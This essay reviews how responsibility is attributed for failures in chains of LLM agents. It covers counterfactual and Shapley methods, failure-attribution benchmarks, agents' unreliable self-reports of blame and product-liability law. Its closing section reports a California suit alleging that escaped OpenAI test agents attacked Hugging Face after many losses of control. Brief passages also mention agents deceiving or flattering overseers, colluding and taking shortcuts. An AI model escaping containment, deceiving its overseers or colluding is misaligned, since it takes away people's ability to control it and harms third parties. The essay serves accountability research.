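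These tests can go wrong when one agent's action depends on another's. In an example from the philosophical literature, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin who sees this adds poison only because the antidote is there. Halpern and Pearl's test counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Something similar could happen in a pipeline if a coding agent takes a risky shortcut only because it can see that a reviewer comes next.

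Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic therefore propose a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. They compared definitions on Goofspiel, a card game. In games with 12 actions in total, Halpern and Pearl's test usually picked out at least two actions that failed one of the new requirements. Correcting for these violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on how the method converted causes into responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues' own methods also prevent an agent from reducing its share of responsibility by making more mistakes that would all need correcting.

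Once a change to one action has a known effect, we can ask how that effect reached the outcome. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare three versions of a run:

- Y₀ is the actual outcome.
- Y₁ is the expected outcome after the change, with everything that would follow from it.
- Y₂ is the expected outcome if the action itself stays the same but all later agents act as they would have after the change.

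The total effect then splits into two parts:

Y₁ − Y₀ = (Y₂ − Y₀) + (Y₁ − Y₂)

The first bracket is the effect through the later agents' actions, and the second is the effect through the state of the environment. The method divides the first effect among the agents by Shapley value and the second among the states according to how much each reduces the uncertainty.

In a simulated hospital case, a clinician followed an AI system's recommendation and the treatment failed. Overriding the recommendation at step 10 would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of that probability, 0.374 came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 from the change in the patient's condition. If the clinician could not be expected to predict the AI's later responses, the method would assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the action instead of all of it.

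The paper's LLM experiment shows a limit of this approach. An LLM planner instructed two simulated actors collecting objects on a grid. The researchers forced one actor to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The method attributed none of the effect to the planner. The planner could affect the environment only through the actors, so its new instruction counted as part of the actor's contribution. In a strict pipeline where only C's answer affects the outcome, the same rule would attribute to C all of the effect that passes through later agents. A designer who wants to credit the agent that wrote an instruction needs a different rule.

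A 2026 account avoids the need for counterfactuals about a single run. In May, Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed assigning responsibility for the agents' *strategies*, meaning how likely they are to take each action in each situation. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car brakes, it fails to stop 20% of the time, while the second fails to stop 60% of the time. The method calculates the probability of a crash when some cars keep to what they did and the others do their best to avoid one:

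| Cars that keep to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Only the first | 0.60 |
| Only the second | 0.20 |
| Both | 1.00 |

With two cars, the Shapley value is the average of what each one adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

First car: ½ × (0.60 − 0.12) + ½ × (1.00 − 0.20) = 0.64
Second car: ½ × (0.20 − 0.12) + ½ × (1.00 − 0.60) = 0.24

The first car bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, and nobody is responsible for the remaining 0.12, the chance of a crash even if both cars had braked. For an LLM pipeline, this method would avoid assuming that a repaired agent is always right, because it would compare the agent with the best it could really do. But someone has to work out what that best is, and the number of groups to compare doubles with each agent, from 8 for three agents to 1,024 for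 ten.

### The first benchmark for automatic attribution

Developers rarely have the probabilities that these methods need, so most practical work uses a language model to read the log of a failed run. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems: 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and 126 from systems that an algorithm generated for each task. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours finding the decisive errors and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

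Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the agent and step that caused a failure. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. Reading the whole log was best at identifying the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best at identifying the step, but its average accuracy was only 14.2%. These averages combine tests with and without access to the task's correct answer.

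The methods' accuracy at identifying the step that caused a failure fell towards zero in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. The reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better than GPT-4o. But when the results were combined across all the Magentic-One runs, each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, which may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first.

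An accuracy of 14.2% looks even weaker next to simple guesses. On Magentic-One runs, the step-by-step method found 8.8% of decisive errors when it wasn't given the task's right answer. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step gets 12% without reading anything, and they argue that papers should report how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. On some sets of customer-service runs, the last-step rule is right 67% to 96% of the time because, by convention, an unfinished task's error is labeled at the point where the agent gave up. The rule does little better than chance on failures with a real point of no return.

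Some of the apparent weakness comes from disagreement about definitions. On one set of airline runs, a Mistral model agreed with the labels 41% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that the decisive step of an unfinished task was the point where the agent gave up, agreement rose to 85%.

People also disagree about which steps cause a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tanjim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. In one example, the experts' answers depend on whether they think the system should have searched the web first or written code first. The paper's benchmark therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them and scores a model from 0 to 1 on how well its ranking matches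 theirs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on runs from generated systems and 0.44 on the longer runs from hand-built systems, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. Their results partly support this, but producing a good ranking is easier than identifying the exact step, and 0.44 leaves a lot of room for improvement. Combining several models from different companies raised the score on hand-built systems to 0.50.

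### Fuller logs and traced errors

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues report that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer can't reliably find the cause of the failure from outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, with each agent's full input, its configuration and software for rerunning the system. The table shows the accuracy of an agent that searches the logs with access to the task's correct answer.

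| What the investigator can use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full logs | 66% | 30% |
| Full logs and reruns | 67% | 33% |

Full logs help much more than reruns do. With the inputs, a reader can tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it, which isn't possible from a list of outputs alone. Reruns found only six more of the 220 steps, perhaps because the method mostly made single-step checks of candidates it had already chosen. Most of Magentic-One's decisive steps come early in a run, where errors remained especially hard to find. The method located 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third.

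Another way to improve is to trace how an error spreads. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts from the wrong final answer and works backwards through the steps whose information the answer used. It then works forwards to find where an error enters, is passed on or is corrected. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. These two searches produce up to four candidates, and a language model judges which correction would have made the run succeed. The table gives the share of decisive steps found on Who&When without access to the right answer.

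| Method | Magentic-One | Generated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| CHIEF, the best earlier method | 29.3% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 32.8% | 50.0% |

Methods have improved since 2025, and EMFA scores far above the 12% and 16% that Naagarajan and Streif's best fixed-position rules achieve. Its lead over CHIEF is less certain, because their 3.45-point gap on 58 runs amounts to two runs.

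EMFA's own variants show the contribution of error tracing more clearly. The same final judge picked the right step in 19.0% of Magentic-One runs when a language model chose the candidates directly, and in 31.0% when the candidates came from tracing alone. On the generated systems, tracing alone gave a smaller gain, from 29.4% to 33.3%. Adding the search for loops raised this to 50.0%, though it also gave the judge more candidates to choose from. The judge only predicts the effect of each correction, so EMFA never tests whether the correction would work.

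Trained models do better still on data like their training data. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, August 2026) reports a model that found the responsible agent in 81.0% of cases and the step in 63.3%. The model represents a run as two linked graphs, one of steps and one of agents, and treats what came before a step separately from what followed it. On the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the step 32.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash 23.3%. The test data come from TracerTraj, where an automated process created the labels, partly by inserting faults. Inserted faults have a known location, but they may be easier to recognize than an agent's own mistakes, as with the disabled agent in REPA's tests. These figures therefore can't be compared directly with those for Who&When.

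Even a perfect account of one failure would not answer every question about it, because different parts of an action can have different sources. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight booking. The decision to cancel comes from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's first request. If the agent canceled the wrong booking, an auditor should look for the source of the number. If it canceled a booking that the rules protect, the auditor should look for the source of the decision.

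Their benchmark has 1,396 such questions, each with one correct source. Their system ranks the earlier steps with three small models and uses a larger one when those disagree. The system found the source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best single frontier model. It traces where the information in the log came from, but they don't claim that it shows what caused the choice inside the model.

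### Asking the agents themselves

Asking the agents who was at fault would take much less effort. The best evidence on this comes from *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, November 2026), in which 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B played a game about risk in pairs. Each partner chose how far to venture towards a predator for a larger reward, and the midpoint of the two choices decided the outcome for both. After each round, the agents divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner.

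The agents took slightly more credit for successes than blame for failures, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who had played the same game showed a larger bias, of 0.08. The agents' reports were somewhat informative, because agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. But this link was weaker after failures, when a developer most needs an accurate report, than after successes. In people it was stronger after failures.

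Okada and colleagues warn against relying on agents' own reports of blame for oversight. Their main reason is that an agent's division of blame had almost no relation to how much it compromised with its partner, after controlling for how far apart the two had started. This shows that the reports are a poor guide to how an agent will behave. It doesn't show how often they identify the agent at fault, since both partners contributed to every outcome. The study tested only one model, from 2024, using personas the researchers assigned.

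An agent's report is also limited by what the agent can see. In the strict chain, C reads only B's message, so if that message is wrong but plausible, C can only guess whether B is at fault. Giving C the full log would help, but C would then be doing the same job as any other model that reads logs. If C runs on the same model as B, it is also more likely to accept B's mistakes, because models often share errors. A separate investigator with the full inputs and a different base model is a better choice, and rerunning the pipeline with and without its suggested correction can test its answer.

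## Who answers for what a chain of agents does

Even a well-tested finding that agent B caused a failure doesn't settle who should pay for the damage. B is software, so it owns nothing and can't be fined, and courts look for a person or a company to hold responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case from 2023, two lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) traces the delegation from the client to his law firm, then to the lawyers and finally to ChatGPT. The judge punished the lawyers and their firm. OpenAI bore no responsibility, because the duty to give the court accurate information belonged to the lawyers.

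A person can also help to cause something without having to answer for it when no software is involved. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example in which a bus passenger doesn't take the empty seat between two strangers, who meet as a result and later marry. The passenger helped to cause the marriage, but nobody would ask the passenger to account for it.

### Who controls which probabilities

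Several parties shape each agent's factor in the joint distribution.

| Party | What it controls | Effect on the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and built-in safeguards | Changes the kernel of every agent that runs on the model |
| Pipeline builder | Prompts, tools, wiring and handoff format | Changes single kernels and which earlier messages each one depends on |
| Operator | Permissions, shared files, monitoring and the kinds of task accepted | Changes what agents can do, what they share and which inputs are common |
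| User | The task and any documents supplied with it | Sets the input x |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists much the same four groups. It cites the spread of responsibility among them as one reason to doubt that existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI.

The parties' choices also interact. Suppose an agent fails 9% of the time with its current model and prompt, and changing either one would cut this to 1%. The developer and the builder could each have prevented most of the failures, but the probabilities don't show whose job that was.

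*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a way to calculate each party's share of responsibility. The method scores each component's causal contribution to a harm, then uses a list of who supplied what to convert the scores into shares. The list would be useful even without the scores, because a victim would know whom to ask. The scores are less dependable. In the example with agents A, B and C, A's share was 14% or 43%, depending on what a repaired agent was assumed to do.

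### Principals and their agents

Gabison and Xian's April 2025 paper starts from principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who acts on the principal's behalf. Under existing US law, a principal can be liable for carelessly choosing or supervising an agent. A principal can also be vicariously liable, meaning liable for the agent's own wrongdoing, as a taxi company is when its driver hits a pedestrian on the job.

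The paper's "inherent issues" arise even with a single LLM agent. The same request in different words can produce different behavior, no set of instructions covers every situation, and an agent may flatter or deceive the person overseeing it. The legal relationship also requires both sides to consent, and Gabison and Xian think LLM agents can't yet do so in any real sense. Many scholars would therefore treat AI agents as products. A maker is usually liable for a defective product even if it was careful, whereas a service provider is usually liable only if it was careless. Whether software is a product or a service still depends on the facts of each case.

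Coordination among agents can create emergent issues. A person may deal only with an orchestrator, which chooses and directs other agents that the person doesn't see. One agent's error can cause errors in the agents after it, and agents can collude. Gabison and Xian expect the person's main legal risk to shift from careless selection to careless supervision once agents choose other agents. They warn that making only the orchestrator liable would give nobody a reason to improve the agents below it. If a system is too opaque for a victim to show what went wrong, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself.

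Gabison and Xian hold that the ultimate principal is always a human. *Operational Agency* (2026) casts doubt on this for platforms where an agent picks up strategies from thousands of others, because its harmful act may not trace back to any one person's choices. Gabison and Xian limited their analysis to systems of up to a few dozen agents because they didn't expect much larger ones to become practical soon. Fifteen months later, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in one evaluation.

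### Liability that passes up the chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, proposes a scheme for agents that hire other agents, possibly from other companies. Suppose A hires B, and B hires C. A has no contract with C and may not be able to inspect its work, so B has to check C's work and send A a signed record of the check along with the result. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A claims from B, and B then claims from C.

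If the loss is $100,000 and the company behind C can pay only $20,000, A still recovers the full amount from B, and B is left $80,000 short. B therefore has a reason to check C's finances as well as C's work. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents put down a deposit before starting, which they lose if the work is bad.

In a long chain, a user can't be expected to audit an agent many steps away. The paper proposes a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Two other proposals aim to prevent harm. An agent that delegates part of its task passes on only the permissions needed for that part, and it keeps splitting the task until someone can check each piece.

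The paper reports no tests of these ideas. An agent's promise to accept liability is worth something only if a person or company backs it and can pay. A signature proves who wrote a report but doesn't prove that the report is true. Checking every piece can miss faults in how the pieces fit together, as with the four forecasts that added up to 2.50.

### Agents that explain themselves

Cranefield and Oren (April 2026) want agents themselves to take part in accountability. In the three-phase process they describe, the agent gives an account of what it did, the party entitled to that account questions it, and that party then reaches a judgment. The judgment can lead to a penalty, but also to compensation, a correction of the error or a change that prevents a repeat. Some of these remedies make sense even when nobody was at fault.

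Their fictional example is an earthquake rescue. A robot carrying supplies takes a detour to make way for a more urgent rescue, meets an obstacle that isn't on its map and arrives hours late. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow a request only if the map is at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. Every robot had followed its rules, so the operator lowers the minimum age to one hour. The operator also sends a drone with the supplies.

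The operator also tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone maintenance. Several break down a few days later, and the operator has to answer for not consulting a technician. Giving an account led to a better rule, but also to a new failure.

The robots in this story remember everything relevant and report it truthfully. LLM agents' own accounts are much less reliable, so a real system would have to rely on logs that the agents can't alter. Cranefield and Oren leave open how much an agent should record and how it should choose what to report.

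### A harmful dose from parts that worked

Suppose a hospital buys a pipeline that calculates drug doses. One supplier's agent copies the patient's weight from the medical record, and its specification requires it to pass on the number exactly as written. Another supplier's agent takes a weight in kilograms and multiplies it by 5 to get the dose in milligrams. The builder connected the two without noticing that some records use pounds. A patient whose weight is recorded as 176 pounds, or about 80 kilograms, should get 400 milligrams but gets 880.

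Both agents met their specifications. The first supplier could have prevented the harm by converting the weight to kilograms, the second by rejecting a number without a unit, and the builder by adding a conversion between the two agents. Any one of these changes would have been enough, so the Shapley value gives each company a third of the responsibility. The three possible liability rules give very different results.

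**One rule would hold liable the party whose component erred.** If "erred" means breaking a specification, nobody is liable in this case and the patient gets nothing. Suppliers would also have a reason to promise as little as possible. The rule is harder to apply when a specification is a rate, because an agent specified as 99% accurate can meet that specification and still misread this patient's weight. A court would then have to decide whether to judge the agent's record or this one output.

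Under **builder liability**, the party that assembled the chain pays for all the harm. This rule fits the case well, because the builder could see both specifications and could easily have added a conversion. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) finds a precedent in corporate law, which holds the firm liable rather than its individual employees. The rule fits less well when the harm comes from a hidden flaw in the base model. The builder may have had no way to find the flaw, and the model's developer has little reason to fix it unless the builder can recover the money from the developer.

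When several companies share liability, a court can assign each a percentage of the damages or make each liable for the full amount, which lawyers call joint and several liability. If the harm comes to $300,000, the three shares are equal and the builder is bankrupt, the patient gets $200,000 under the percentage approach. Under joint and several liability, either supplier may have to pay all $300,000 and has little hope of recovering the builder's share. Gabison and Xian note that courts dislike estimating percentages and turn to joint and several liability when they can't separate the causes.

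*Acting with AI* (2026) also favors sharing responsibility. It proposes that courts look at how the person and the AI system planned the task together, so they don't have to trace every causal step. That evidence wouldn't help much here, because the fault lay in a handoff that no person saw.

The hospital might instead blame a nurse who approved the dose. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating such a "moral crumple zone", where a person without real control is there mainly to absorb liability. A nurse who saw only the final figure, among hundreds of others that day, would have had little chance of catching the error.

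For this case, the best rule seems to be that the builder pays the patient and can then claim from a supplier whose component was defective.

### European and American rules

European law comes close to that rule. The EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness, along with the maker of a defective component that caused the defect. Article 11 exempts the component maker if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from its manufacturer's instructions. If several companies are liable, Article 12 allows the victim to claim the full amount from any of them.

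In the dosing case, the builder would probably be liable as the manufacturer, while the suppliers could argue that the mismatch came from the builder's design. The directive doesn't help many other victims of AI agents. As the French trade publication ActuIA notes in *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

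A separate AI Liability Directive would have covered more of these claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and argues for a new attempt. Lawmakers were split on the idea in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

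The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers responsibility only inside the companies that provide models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it independently. These assignments don't divide liability between a developer and the businesses that build on its model.

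In the United States, most of these questions fall under state law. Many courts consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a nonbinding summary by legal scholars. Under Section 5 of its 1998 volume on products, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially took part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. The suppliers in the dosing case would be at greater risk of liability if they had helped the builder design the handoff.

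Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is central to the suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and has admitted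 losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only incidents that came before the attack can help show that it was foreseeable.

The state's argument concerns the test environment, the safeguards and the monitoring, which OpenAI controlled as the operator, so the state doesn't have to show which of the roughly 700 attacking agents did what. An operator can foresee a harm without being able to predict which agent will cause it. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one would do so would be 86%. At a press conference, Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," as Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

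The complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The case is unlikely to settle how companies should share liability along a chain, because OpenAI developed the models, set up the evaluation and ran it.

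OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office. The changes may affect what a court orders OpenAI to do next, but they came too late to show that it took enough care before July. His point about other labs could help the state, since it is easier to argue that a problem was foreseeable if every major lab has identified it.
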